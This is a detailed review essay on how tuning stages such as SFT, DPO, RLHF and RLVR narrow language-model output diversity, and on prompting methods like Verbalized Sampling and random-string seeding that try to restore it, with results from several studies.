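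Lake and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What medicine should I take when I get a cold?" They show five answers from a base model. The first recommends common painkillers, the second recommends a hot bath, fluids and rest, and the third warns against needless antibiotics. The fourth explains how drugs are classified, and the fifth is a fragment of computer data listing two medicines with their doses. The tuned model's answer leaves out little of value from these five. It lists several types of medicine, advises rest and fluids, and adds that antibiotics won't help.

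None of this conflicts with the mathematics of the RLHF objective. If raters like comprehensive answers, a tuned model's answers can vary less from sample to sample while each one covers many points. The disagreement is about what is lost when the answers vary less.

### Three versions of one model

Lake and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2: the base model, the tuned Llama 2 Chat, and the base model with a prompt called URIAL. The prompt contains general instructions and three example questions with human-written answers. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it helps separate what training adds from what a base model can already do.

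The researchers used 434 short yes-or-no questions on contested topics, such as "Is the gender wage gap a myth?", and 50 open-ended ones, such as "How can I improve my time management skills?" Each model answered each question five times. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, and the researchers measured self-similarity by the overlap in word stems. They also included OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

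| Model | Contested: self-similarity | Words | Helpfulness | Open-ended: self-similarity | Words | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 0.17 | 37 | 2.21 | 0.11 | 149 | 3.08 |
| Llama 2 base with URIAL | 0.23 | 203 | 4.00 | 0.24 | 261 | 4.34 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 0.36 | 412 | 4.78 | 0.34 | 552 | 4.94 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 | 98 | 4.37 | 0.36 | 355 | 4.90 |

Llama 2 Chat's answers to the contested questions are about eleven times as long as the base model's and about twice as similar to one another. GPT-4 also rates them as far more helpful.

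Some of that similarity may come from length alone. Suppose 200 word stems are relevant to a question and every answer uses a random selection of them. Two answers with 20 stems each share two on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.05. Two answers with 100 stems each share 50 on average, which gives a similarity of about 0.33, even though the selection is just as random.

Length can't fully explain why tuned models' answers are alike, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the contested questions are the most alike and are fairly short. They also don't fit well with the idea that tuning merges several answers into one. GPT-4 rated their depth at 3.08, against 4.48 for Llama 2 Chat, so a tuned model's answers can be uniform without being especially comprehensive.

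### Is anything useful missing?

To test whether tuning discards good content, Lake and colleagues compared each Llama 2 Chat answer with five answers from the base model, both with and without the URIAL prompt. They measured coverage in two ways. The first was the word-stem overlap used in the self-similarity score, this time between a base answer and a tuned one. For the second, GPT-4 rated on a five-point scale how much of the base answer was new and how much was redundant given the tuned one. GPT-4 also rated how helpful each base answer was. If tuning had lost a lot of good content, many base answers would be helpful but poorly covered by the tuned answer.

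Lake and colleagues found little sign that tuning loses helpful content. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the tuned answer tended to get low ratings for helpfulness, while helpful ones mostly overlapped with the tuned answer. But they report this only for the 50 open-ended questions, not for the 434 contested ones, where a missing viewpoint would matter most.

The word-based measure is weak evidence because short answers score low on coverage even when they add nothing. If a base answer has 20 stems and all of them appear in a tuned answer with 200, its coverage is only 0.1. If GPT-4 also rates short answers as unhelpful, length alone could produce the pattern. GPT-4's judgement of coverage doesn't have this flaw, so it is the main evidence for the finding.

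It also depends on GPT-4's judgment of what is helpful. Asked whether Pluto is a planet, the base model answered in one sentence that it is not, which Lake and colleagues use as an example of the short, unhelpful answers that base models give. Plenty of readers would prefer that sentence to the answer from Llama 2 Chat, which began by describing a debate among astronomers, reached the same conclusion by the end of its first paragraph, and then continued for several more.

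Lake and colleagues reply that a judge's biases matter little when the same judge ranks similar systems, and they generally agreed with GPT-4's rankings in a small manual check. Their reply works if GPT-4 scores every system too harshly or too generously, but not if GPT-4, itself a tuned model, gives higher scores to long and balanced answers. Its rankings would then consistently favour Llama 2 Chat and barely penalise it for lacking a firm one-sided argument that tuning had removed.

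The small number of samples is another limitation. An answer that the base model gives 5% of the time has only a 23% chance of appearing among five samples. Lake and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes unlikely words even less likely. For example, a token with a probability of 10% falls to about 1.2% if the only alternative has a probability of 90%. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether tuned answers cover the base model's common answers, but it provides little evidence about the rare ones.

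### From one side per answer to both sides in each

For the contested questions, Lake and colleagues instead looked at stances, which GPT-4 labeled "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The base model mostly took one side, while Llama 2 Chat mostly presented both.

They then calculated the entropy of the five labels for each question. With five answers and four possible labels, the entropy can take only six values, from 0 when all five answers get the same label to 1.33 when they split 2/1/1/1. Llama 2 Chat's values were much lower than the base model's. If the base model gives three "yes" answers and two "no" answers to a question, the effective number of stances (the exponential of the entropy) is 1.96, whereas for five "both" answers it is 1.

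Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism, using Sorensen and colleagues' terms. Each answer now contains the variety that used to be spread across many answers. A person who asks once clearly benefits, since the base model would probably have given them only one side. But a person who asks 50 times gains much less from the later answers than they would from the base model's later answers.

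Both terms need some care here. Lake and colleagues didn't compare the base model with any population, as a test of distributional pluralism would require. They showed that its answers varied, which is a weaker property. GPT-4 could also label an answer "both" for a sentence or two on each side, which falls well short of Overton pluralism. The questions also include "Were there dinosaurs on Noah's Ark?", where presenting both sides equally would be false balance. (Whether developers want both-sides answers in the first place is a separate matter.)

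An answer that lists both views also leaves out how often the base model gave each. If the base model answers "yes" four times out of five to one question and "no" four times out of five to another, but the tuned model presents both sides every time, the two questions look the same. The original proportions may have had little to do with the truth or public opinion, but they are needed to reconstruct the base model's distribution, and sampling more both-sides answers won't recover them.

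The reasoning behind a view can disappear in the same way. GPT-4 judged coverage under instructions to consider only whether the base answer added new information. If a base answer argues step by step from the cost of housing to a case against rent control, and the tuned answer mentions the same points in a list of pros and cons, GPT-4 could fairly call the base answer redundant. But a reader of the tuned answer wouldn't see how those points support one another, or how much weight the base answer gave to each.

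### Getting a base model to answer like a tuned one

In the second half of their paper, Lake and colleagues ask whether tuned answers contain anything that a base model couldn't have produced. They argue that if a prompt can reliably bring out a behaviour, it makes sense to say that the model already had the capacity for it. So they tried to make the base model imitate Llama 2 Chat, using increasingly informative prompts.

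Each question's score compares a Llama 2 Chat answer with whichever of five base-model answers shared the most word stems with it. On the contested questions, the average similarity was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.24 with the three human-written examples. It rose to 0.26 when Llama 2 Chat had written the example answers, and to 0.27 when the examples were also chosen to resemble the question. It was highest, at 0.31, when the prompt included a short summary of Llama 2 Chat's answer to the same question, compared with an average of 0.36 between two of Llama 2 Chat's own answers. On the open-ended questions, the two figures were almost equal, at 0.33 and 0.34. With Mistral 7B, another small model, the summary prompt reached 0.35 on the contested questions, the same as the similarity between the tuned version's own answers.

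This test favors the base model because it compares the best of five imitations with an average pair of tuned answers. The average imitation on the contested questions scored only 0.25. The summaries also gave the base model the content, since GPT-4 wrote them with instructions to include all the important information. The result shows that the base model could turn that content into an assistant-style answer, but not that it would have produced the content without the summaries.

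The quality ratings are better evidence because they don't depend on such hints. Three fixed examples raised the base model's helpfulness rating on the contested questions from 2.21 to 4.00. Examples of Llama 2 Chat's answers to similar questions raised it to 4.41, close to Llama 2 Chat's own 4.78. The three fixed examples concern a friend who stole money, a police interrogation and renewable energy. None is a contested yes-or-no question, yet they also made the base model's stances more consistent between samples. The assistant format therefore seems to produce some of the narrowing without preference tuning.

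Lake and colleagues take all this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They found that 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to turn a base model into a capable assistant. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises later work that finds much of the difference between base and tuned models in a narrow set of stylistic tokens, but adds that reasoning ability may be less superficial.

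The hypothesis is hard to test while words like "knowledge" and "capabilities" remain undefined. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a model to a given score on a task. The program can contain a prompt, training data or changes to the weights. If a short program is enough, most of the necessary information must already be in the model. With a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte), the open model Olmo 3 32B scored 72.2% on grade-school mathematics problems. The base models they tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help.

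Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that the stages after pretraining make good performance much easier to reach. The base version of the smaller Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. For the fully trained version, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. They acknowledge that part of this effect may arise because the developers trained the model on data from the same benchmark. Still, the result suggests a more careful version of the hypothesis, in which pretraining supplies most of the ability and later training makes it readily available.

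Even if that is right, it doesn't settle whether tuning loses answers. Suppose 1% of a base model's answers resemble a tuned model's, and the tuned model gives only answers of that kind. A suitable prompt could get the base model to produce everything the tuned model does, but the tuned model would have lost the other 99% of the base model's answers. Imitation experiments show that the base model can produce the tuned model's answers. Lake and colleagues have only the coverage test to support the claim that little of value lies outside the tuned distribution.

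### More good answers, and more repetition among them

Lake and colleagues used 2023 models with up to 7 billion parameters and caution that larger models or larger-scale tuning might give different results. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the filtering idea on more recent models with up to 70 billion parameters. They measured only the variety among good answers, which they call effective semantic diversity.

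The study's main test judges programs by running them instead of using a language model as the judge. The researchers wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks, each of which describes the input and lets the model decide what the program does with it. Each model wrote 32 programs per task. A program counted as valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a value, and two valid programs counted as the same if they gave the same outputs on every input.

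A made-up example shows how this can reverse the usual result. Suppose 16 of an SFT model's 32 programs are valid and 12 of those are distinct, while a preference-tuned model writes 28 valid programs, of which 16 are distinct. The preference-tuned model has more distinct valid programs, but they make up only 57% of its valid programs, compared with 75% for the SFT model.

Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in their data. Models with a reinforcement learning stage had higher effective diversity than SFT models, because many more of their programs worked. When the comparison included only valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than the SFT models. Tuning had removed failures, as the filtering account predicts, and had also narrowed the range of successes. (Experiments on Olmo 3, covered later, separate these two effects stage by stage.)

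Preference tuning may not have caused the gain in effective diversity, though. The reinforcement learning models in this comparison come from the Tülu 3 family, which was trained with DPO and then with RLVR, which uses verifiable rewards. Comparing SFT with DPO better isolates the effect of human preferences, and in that comparison the gain on the programming tasks was small enough to be due to chance.

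For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1 mini rate each story's quality and the similarity between pairs of stories. A pair's combined score is the difference between the stories multiplied by the quality of both. Here are the results for Llama 3.1 70B with a plain prompt, all out of 100.

| Training | Quality | Difference between stories | Combined score |
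|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.1 | 59.9 | 18.0 |
| SFT | 68.3 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 90.2 | 24.9 | 17.9 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 92.0 | 21.2 | 16.0 |

DPO made the stories much better but also much more alike, and the combined score fell. With other prompts, the last two versions sometimes scored higher. Across all the models and prompts, DPO models had higher raw scores than the matching SFT models in six of 12 comparisons, and reinforcement learning models did in four of nine. Shypula and colleagues report statistical tests that show a clear advantage for both, which is hard to reconcile with these scores. The SFT models beat their base models in 11 of 12 comparisons, so for stories, the gain in good variety over the base model seems to come mainly from learning to imitate good answers.

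Whether a higher share of good answers makes up for more repetition depends partly on how hard it is to sample and check them. With only 32 attempts, a model that seldom fails has a large advantage. If sampling takes little compute and a program can discard the failures, one could keep sampling the SFT model until it has written just as many valid programs, and more of them would be distinct. That is harder with essays, because somebody has to read them to find the good ones.

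## The case that prompting can bring the wider distribution back

A model has a separate output distribution for every prompt, so a narrow one for "Tell me a joke about coffee" doesn't imply a narrow one for "Tell me five jokes about coffee". Some researchers therefore argue that tuning mainly changes which answer the model gives to a plain question, and that a different prompt can still elicit the others. If they are right, users can recover much of the lost variety without access to the base model or the weights.

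*Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026), an analysis of about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models, supports part of this case. The poems were often repetitive for common forms and topics, but they were nearly as varied as human poems when the prompt was unusual. The study calls this "model laziness" and advises people who want variety to ask for unique content. The term describes the gap between what a model usually writes and what it can write, but doesn't explain it.

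### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute narrowing partly to raters' preference for familiar text, propose a prompting method called Verbalized Sampling. The system prompt instructs the model to give five possible responses to each query, each with a numeric probability, and to sample them at random, either from the full distribution or only from responses with a probability below 0.10. The user then makes an ordinary request, such as for a story about a bear. A program reads the reply and either draws one story according to the stated probabilities or keeps all five, in which case six calls produce thirty stories.

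Suppose the model answers a request for a city with a list of probabilities: Lisbon 0.40, Nairobi 0.25, Osaka 0.15, Lima 0.10 and Oslo 0.10. A program that samples from this list will pick Nairobi a quarter of the time, even if the model writes the same list on every call, because the program supplies the randomness.

This is also the core of Zhang and colleagues' argument for the method. They imagine a fully collapsed model, which always gives the most typical reply to any prompt, and compare three prompts:

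- A request for one joke always returns the same joke.
- A request for five jokes always returns the same list. With nothing to distinguish the five, a program can only pick evenly among them.
- A request for jokes with probabilities always returns the same list and the same numbers. The most typical reply to this prompt is itself a distribution, and a program that draws from it can reproduce uneven proportions.

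Their proof shows that the third kind of reply could match the base model's distribution exactly if the list contains every possible answer and the stated probabilities are right. If a stated probability is off, the chance of drawing that answer is off by the same amount. The proof therefore establishes what the format can express, but experiments are needed to measure how accurate the stated probabilities are.

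### What Verbalized Sampling achieved

Zhang and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling on models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. In creative writing, it produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much semantic diversity as asking for one answer at a time. For example, five direct requests for a joke about cars all produced the same pun about a fork in the road, while Verbalized Sampling produced five different jokes.

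They also compared it with a plain list, which asks for several answers without probabilities. The first three rows below show human ratings, from 1 to 4, of how much the texts in a pair differed. The fourth row comes from 40 questions with at least 20 valid answers each, such as "Name a US state". The last row shows the KL divergence between simulated die rolls and a fair die, where lower is better.

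| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Valid answers covered by 100 responses | 10% | 64% | 67% |
| Rolls of a die | 0.926 | 0.058 | 0.027 |

For jokes, factual lists and dice, nearly all the improvement comes from asking for a list. The probabilities matter more for poems and stories.

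Verbalized Sampling also increased diversity in a version of Tülu 3 that had gone through SFT and DPO. The model's poems had 24% of the base model's semantic diversity with a direct prompt and 67% with Verbalized Sampling. Zhang and colleagues describe this as recovering the base model's diversity, but the score measures only how much the poems differ from one another. Two sets of poems can be equally varied and have nothing in common, so the result doesn't show that the model regained the base model's range of poems.

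Quality is harder to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the poems, and with the standard prompt the scores fell for six of nine models, although two of the declines were under one point. GPT-4.1 dropped from 68.6 to 63.7 and Llama 3.1 70B from 48.7 to 41.5. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own poems gained the most, rising from 60.6 to 69.7. A variant that requests further batches of five in the same conversation scored higher than direct prompting for eight of the nine models.

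On 300 factual questions, the answer with the highest stated probability was correct 33% of the time, versus 31% for a direct prompt. Zhang and colleagues also report no loss of safety.

The paper says that larger models benefit more, with diversity gains 1.5 to 2 times those of smaller ones. The evidence comes from two pairs of models writing poems. With the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 14.8 percentage points in diversity and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.2, but GPT-4.1 gained only 4.6 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 6.4. In the detailed results for stories and jokes, the smaller model gained slightly more in both pairs. The claim is better supported for quality, which tended to fall more in smaller models when they wrote several answers at once.

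In one experiment, models played people responding to a persuader who asked them to donate up to $2 to charity. The researchers compared the distribution of these donations with that from 200 real conversations. They used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and is zero when they match. It averaged 0.39 with direct prompting, 0.29 with a plain list and 0.20 to 0.25 with Verbalized Sampling. The simulated donors became more realistic as a group, but the models were barely better at predicting what a given person would donate, with the average error for individual conversations falling from 0.65 to about 0.63.

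### A list is not a set of independent draws

When a model writes five answers in one reply, the earlier answers influence the later ones. If it names Lisbon 90% of the time when asked for one city, five independent samples will all be Lisbon 59% of the time, but a list of five different cities will contain Lisbon exactly once. The list would look the same if the model's probability for Lisbon were 30%. Only the probabilities the model states could preserve that difference, and in the test on factual lists Zhang and colleagues counted the answers and ignored the probabilities. The test shows that models can produce many valid answers on request, but it provides little evidence of how likely each answer was to begin with.

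The same problem affects opinions. If a model is asked for five short essays and the first favours rent control, it may make the second oppose it just to avoid repetition. The reader gets a useful range of arguments but can't treat a 3–2 split as evidence that the model leans towards rent control. Independent samples can be counted to estimate the model's leaning, though the estimate may not be useful. Asking for a list can also produce unwarranted variety, because the model has to give five answers even when a question has only one good one.

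A later comparison raises doubts about how much asking for probabilities helps. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) left Verbalized Sampling out of its main experiments because it did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request to list all the answers. On simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers with the plain request and 87.2% when the request also asked for probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4% and 93.8%. The placement of the instruction made a bigger difference for GPT-4o. When the instruction was in the system prompt, as in the original method, coverage fell to 76.3% without probabilities and 77.6% with them.

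These results concern short factual answers, where the plain list also came close in Zhang and colleagues' data, so they don't contradict the findings on poems and stories. They do suggest that much of Verbalized Sampling's effect comes from asking for more than one answer.

### Choosing with a random string

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) ask for one answer per call, so no answer influences another. They prompt the model to write a random string of characters and then use the string to choose its answer.

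Suppose a model must say "heads" 30% of the time and "tails" 70%. It writes "k7Q", whose characters have the standard computer codes 107, 55 and 81. These add up to 243, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 10. If remainders of 0 to 2 mean heads and 3 to 9 mean tails, the answer is tails. Misaki and Akiba found that models usually came up with this procedure, or a more elaborate version, without being given it.

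A model's "random" strings are not truly random, but adding up the codes of many characters cancels much of the bias. If each character independently has an 80% chance of an odd code, the probability that the sum of ten codes is odd differs from one half by only 0.5 × 0.6¹⁰, or 0.3 percentage points. Characters in generated text depend on earlier ones, so Misaki and Akiba also prove a bound that allows for this when the model uses a randomly chosen hash function, a rule that scrambles the whole string into one number.

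The method greatly improved results on tasks with stated odds. GPT-4o was asked to answer "heads" 30% of the time, in ten rounds of 100 trials each. With an ordinary prompt, it scored exactly the same as a model that always says "tails". With the random string, its error fell by 92%. DeepSeek R1 came as close to the 30/70 target as a conventional random number generator did. The method was less reliable for models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters, which could get the arithmetic wrong. The method also fails if a model uses only the first character of the string and that character is usually the same.

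Misaki and Akiba tested open-ended requests with NoveltyBench, which counts how many of eight responses are distinct. DeepSeek R1 averaged 4.70 distinct responses when simply told to be diverse, 5.57 at a temperature of 1.0 and 6.19 with the random string. On the benchmark's opinion questions, the random string raised the count from 4.35 to 5.87.

For most of these questions, the model first listed options and then used the string to pick one, which makes the frequencies hard to interpret. If the list contains four positions on rent control and the string picks evenly, each will appear in about a quarter of the answers, even if the base model almost never took one of them. The method follows a specified distribution very well, but when none is specified, the spread of answers depends on which options the model listed and how it mapped the string to them.

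### Varying the question

Another approach is to ask the same question in many ways and pool the answers. If one wording gets "yes" 95% of the time and another gets "yes" 5% of the time, repeating either one makes the answers look nearly unanimous, while the pooled answers split evenly. The pooled distribution is an average over prompts, so how to interpret it depends on how the prompts differ.

Paraphrasing a prompt and reordering its options average out the effects of wording and order. Misaki and Akiba tried 50 paraphrases of each prompt and shuffled the options. This worked well when every option was supposed to be equally likely, but less well when the target distribution was uneven. Shuffling cancels out a preference for whichever option comes first, but it doesn't help a model choose one option 70% of the time. On NoveltyBench, paraphrasing raised the number of distinct responses from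 4.70 to 5.63, about as much as raising the temperature did.

Multilingual prompting, which *Forty Shades of Blue* lists among the prompting methods for diversity, means asking the same question in several languages. A model's training text differs between languages in content as well as vocabulary, so a question about school meals may bring out different assumptions in Japanese than in French. Pooling the answers averages over these differences, but also over differences in how well the model handles each language. Giving ten languages equal weight also doesn't reproduce the views of the world's population.

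"Opinion fuzzing" is a broader proposal to vary the model, the wording and the simulated point of view together. For example, four models, five wordings and three personas make 60 combinations. The purpose is to calculate an average and to see which factors change the answers. If the estimate of some risk changes by 30 percentage points between wordings but hardly at all between models, a single answer deserves little trust, however often a user gets it. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share much of their training data and are tuned in similar ways.

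Personas need the most caution. A model asked to answer as a landlord and then as a tenant will probably give two views, but the 50–50 split reflects the user's choice to include one of each. The answers may also be stereotypes of what landlords and tenants think.

### Is the stated distribution the right one?

A model has no obvious way to look up the probabilities of its own answers. It generates a figure such as "0.25" the same way it generates any other text, so the figure may be plausible but made up. Checking the figure requires knowing which distribution it should match, and the Verbalized Sampling prompt doesn't specify which one.

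Zhang and colleagues used web text as one target. They had Claude 4 Sonnet list the US states with probabilities, averaged the results over ten trials and compared them with how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open training dataset. The KL divergence was 0.12, a close match. However, how often people write about California differs from how often they would name it when asked for a state, and neither resembles a fair draw from the 50 states. On a contested question, matching web text would favour the views of whoever writes the most.

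Models' stated probabilities have a mixed record as estimates of which answer is correct. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews findings that models' stated confidence is often too high. It also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025), in which asking for a full distribution over the candidate answers made the probabilities more accurate on several datasets. The same request made a small model's probabilities less accurate on a set of olympiad problems.

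For opinions, the most relevant target is the spread of human views, and the evidence on matching it favours asking for a distribution. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared two ways of using a model to predict how a population behaves, either prompting it repeatedly for individual responses and pooling them or asking once for the whole distribution. Most general-purpose models came closer to the human data when they stated the distribution. Centaur-70B, a model built to predict human behaviour, was an exception, ranking second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution.

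In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on items labelled by several people. The labelling tasks were detecting hate speech, identifying emotions in online posts and choosing the better of two chatbot answers. In the stated version, a model estimated the percentage of people who would choose a label. In the sampled version, it named the most likely human label ten times, and the researchers used the label frequencies as its estimate.

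Across 120 matched comparisons, asking the model to state the distribution gave more accurate proportions than repeated sampling in 92.5% of cases, and in 98.3% when the researchers used only items on which people were closely divided. Sampling was better at identifying the majority's choice. But sampling could hardly recover the proportions in this test, because the prompt asked for the most likely label. If 60% of people consider a post hateful, a perfectly informed model should answer "hateful" all ten times. *BehaviorBench* makes a fairer comparison because its repeated prompts ask for individual responses.

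Ni and colleagues also compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek R1 family with RLHF models built on the same base models. They call the R1 family RLVR models, although the smaller ones learned by imitating R1's outputs. On closely divided items, the RLVR models did better in only 18% of comparisons. The table gives the average gap between stated and actual proportions on these items, for prompts without worked examples.

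| Models | Chatbot answers | Hate speech | Positive emotion | Negative emotion | Ambiguous emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, answering directly | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| RLHF, reasoning first | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| RLVR | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The RLHF models improved when they reasoned first, so reasoning in itself doesn't seem to be the problem. On all five datasets, the RLVR models did worse than RLHF models that reasoned first, but on four they did better than RLHF models that answered directly. With worked examples in the prompt, the RLVR models had the largest average error on four of the five datasets. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek R1 and its RLHF counterpart disagreed. In 85% of them, R1 concentrated on the labelling guidelines as though everyone would apply them in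 the same way, while the RLHF model considered people's different backgrounds. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on problems with one correct answer may encourage R1's approach.

All these errors are large. On the closely divided items, between a third and a half of people chose the minority label, so a constant guess of 50% would be off by at most 0.17. Every average error in the table is larger than that, although the constant guess relies on knowing in advance that people disagree about these items. ModernBERT, a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues trained on thousands of human labels, had a lower error than the best language model result on four of the five datasets. For the chatbot answers, its average error was 0.09, compared with 0.18 for the best language model.

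## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training

The idea that RLHF causes "mode collapse" in language models spread partly through a model that OpenAI hadn't trained with RLHF. Later researchers compared checkpoints from known stages of training and found large losses of variety, some from preference tuning and some from the imitation stage before it.

### A famous example and its correction

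*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by a researcher writing as janus, compares two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the tuned model text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", davinci gave a wide range of continuations. Even at a temperature of 1, the tuned model gave nearly the same answer each time, that the question has no single answer and people have to decide for themselves. It often put more than 99% of the probability on a single next token.

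Janus first suspected that the model had learned to answer controversial questions inclusively and had mistaken this question for a controversial one, but similar behaviour appeared on uncontroversial prompts. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci's choices were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42. In a comic story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, the tuned model kept making the lawyer walk out just as the plot got going.

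Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference to the answers about bugs. At 1.9, the answers followed the usual template until the model sampled an unlikely word, then turned into nonsense. When janus edited answers partway through and let the model continue, the new text fitted the edit for a while, then usually returned to the same ending. However, a different prompt could help. When janus presented the request for a number as a Python session, the tuned model's choices became much more even.

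Janus originally blamed RLHF in the post's title, but later heard from several sources that OpenAI hadn't used it for text-davinci-002, and added a correction and an apology. OpenAI had instead fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is a form of imitation. Janus also noted that davinci was probably not the model OpenAI had started from, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of tuning.

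Tests in March 2023 then found that text-davinci-003, which had gone through RLHF, didn't share the preference for 97. Across several prompts for random numbers, the base model's choices were not consistently more even than those of text-davinci-003. The random numbers are therefore poor evidence that RLHF in particular reduces variety. They don't rule it out either, because a model can have many options for each word and still tell the same story every time. Janus relates an anecdote from Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, about a model trained too hard to produce positive text, which steered every story towards a wedding party, whatever the opening. A measure of variety at the next word could easily miss this.

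### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared whole answers from models they had trained themselves. They first used SFT to teach the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, training it on about 120,000 posts with summaries. They then applied RLHF in the strict sense, fitting a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and training the SFT model against it with PPO and a KL penalty (β = 0.05).

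Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1. The researchers measured variety by counting distinct word sequences, adjusted for length, and by calculating the average distance between sentence embeddings. They also used a natural language inference (NLI) classifier to judge whether sentences from different summaries implied or contradicted one another.

The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied than the SFT model's, both in wording and in content as measured by embeddings. The two models did not differ meaningfully on the NLI measure, which is based on how often summaries contradict one another. This is unsurprising, since all the summaries were of one post.

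Kirk and colleagues also compared summaries of different posts, using one summary per post. The RLHF summaries were again less varied than the SFT ones on most measures, but the gap was much smaller. This is weak evidence that RLHF summaries share a style even when their subjects differ.

The researchers also tested best-of-16, which draws 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Across different posts, these summaries were about as varied in wording and embeddings as ordinary SFT summaries, or more varied, and GPT-4 judged them better than the RLHF summaries. Selecting for good summaries therefore doesn't have to make summaries of different posts more alike. However, best-of-16 is a weaker form of selection than PPO, because it can make any given summary at most 16 times as likely as it was under the SFT model, and PPO has no such limit.

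Kirk and colleagues found that a larger KL penalty coefficient, β, lowered quality, as expected, but also reduced the variety of summaries for the same post. The formula for the RLHF optimum predicts that a larger β would preserve more of the SFT model's variety. The mismatch supports the objection that the formula describes an optimum that real training doesn't reach.

Kirk and colleagues found a clear loss of variety only in short summaries, so their experiment is limited evidence about chat assistants. In initial tests on models trained to follow general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in variety. They suspect that their measures work poorly on longer answers, and that the RLHF model's longer answers confused the comparison. They also left the base model out of their diversity comparison, so they measured what RLHF removed after SFT but not what SFT had already removed.

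### Following one model through every stage

Later studies disagreed about which stage matters most. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) lists some of the conflicting findings. Peeperkorn and colleagues attributed the steepest loss in storytelling to DPO, O'Mahony and colleagues attributed the loss in creative tasks to the reward stage, and Dang and colleagues attributed the loss in reasoning to SFT. These studies used different models and data, so each could be right about its own case.

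Karouzos and colleagues instead followed one open model family, Olmo 3, whose developers released checkpoints from each stage. They tested 13 versions with 7 billion parameters, all descended from the same base model along three lines:

- Think is a reasoning model. Its SFT stage used about 2.3 million examples with written-out reasoning, produced by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
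- Instruct answers directly. Its SFT stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources with the reasoning removed. It then went through its own DPO stage and the same kind of reinforcement learning.
- RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO. The developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in six versions with different rewards or lengths of training.

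The reinforcement learning stage for Think and Instruct was RLVR with no KL penalty, so DPO was the only stage that used preferences. A GPT model judged some of the DPO pairs for Instruct. The study therefore tests preference tuning as developers now practise it, and provides little evidence about the tastes of human raters.

Each version answered every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks, most of which had about 500 prompts. For the reasoning models, the researchers compared only the final answers. The average distance between answers' embeddings fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. The Vendi score, which estimates how many fully distinct answers the 16 are equivalent to, fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished models.

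The next table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct model in the second row started from the Think SFT checkpoint, so its variety fell from 100 to 38, rose to 62 after the second round of SFT, and then fell to 39 and 34. Training on imitation data can therefore add variety as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the wider range of sources in the second round helped, though some of the recovery may come from retraining a model that had already narrowed.

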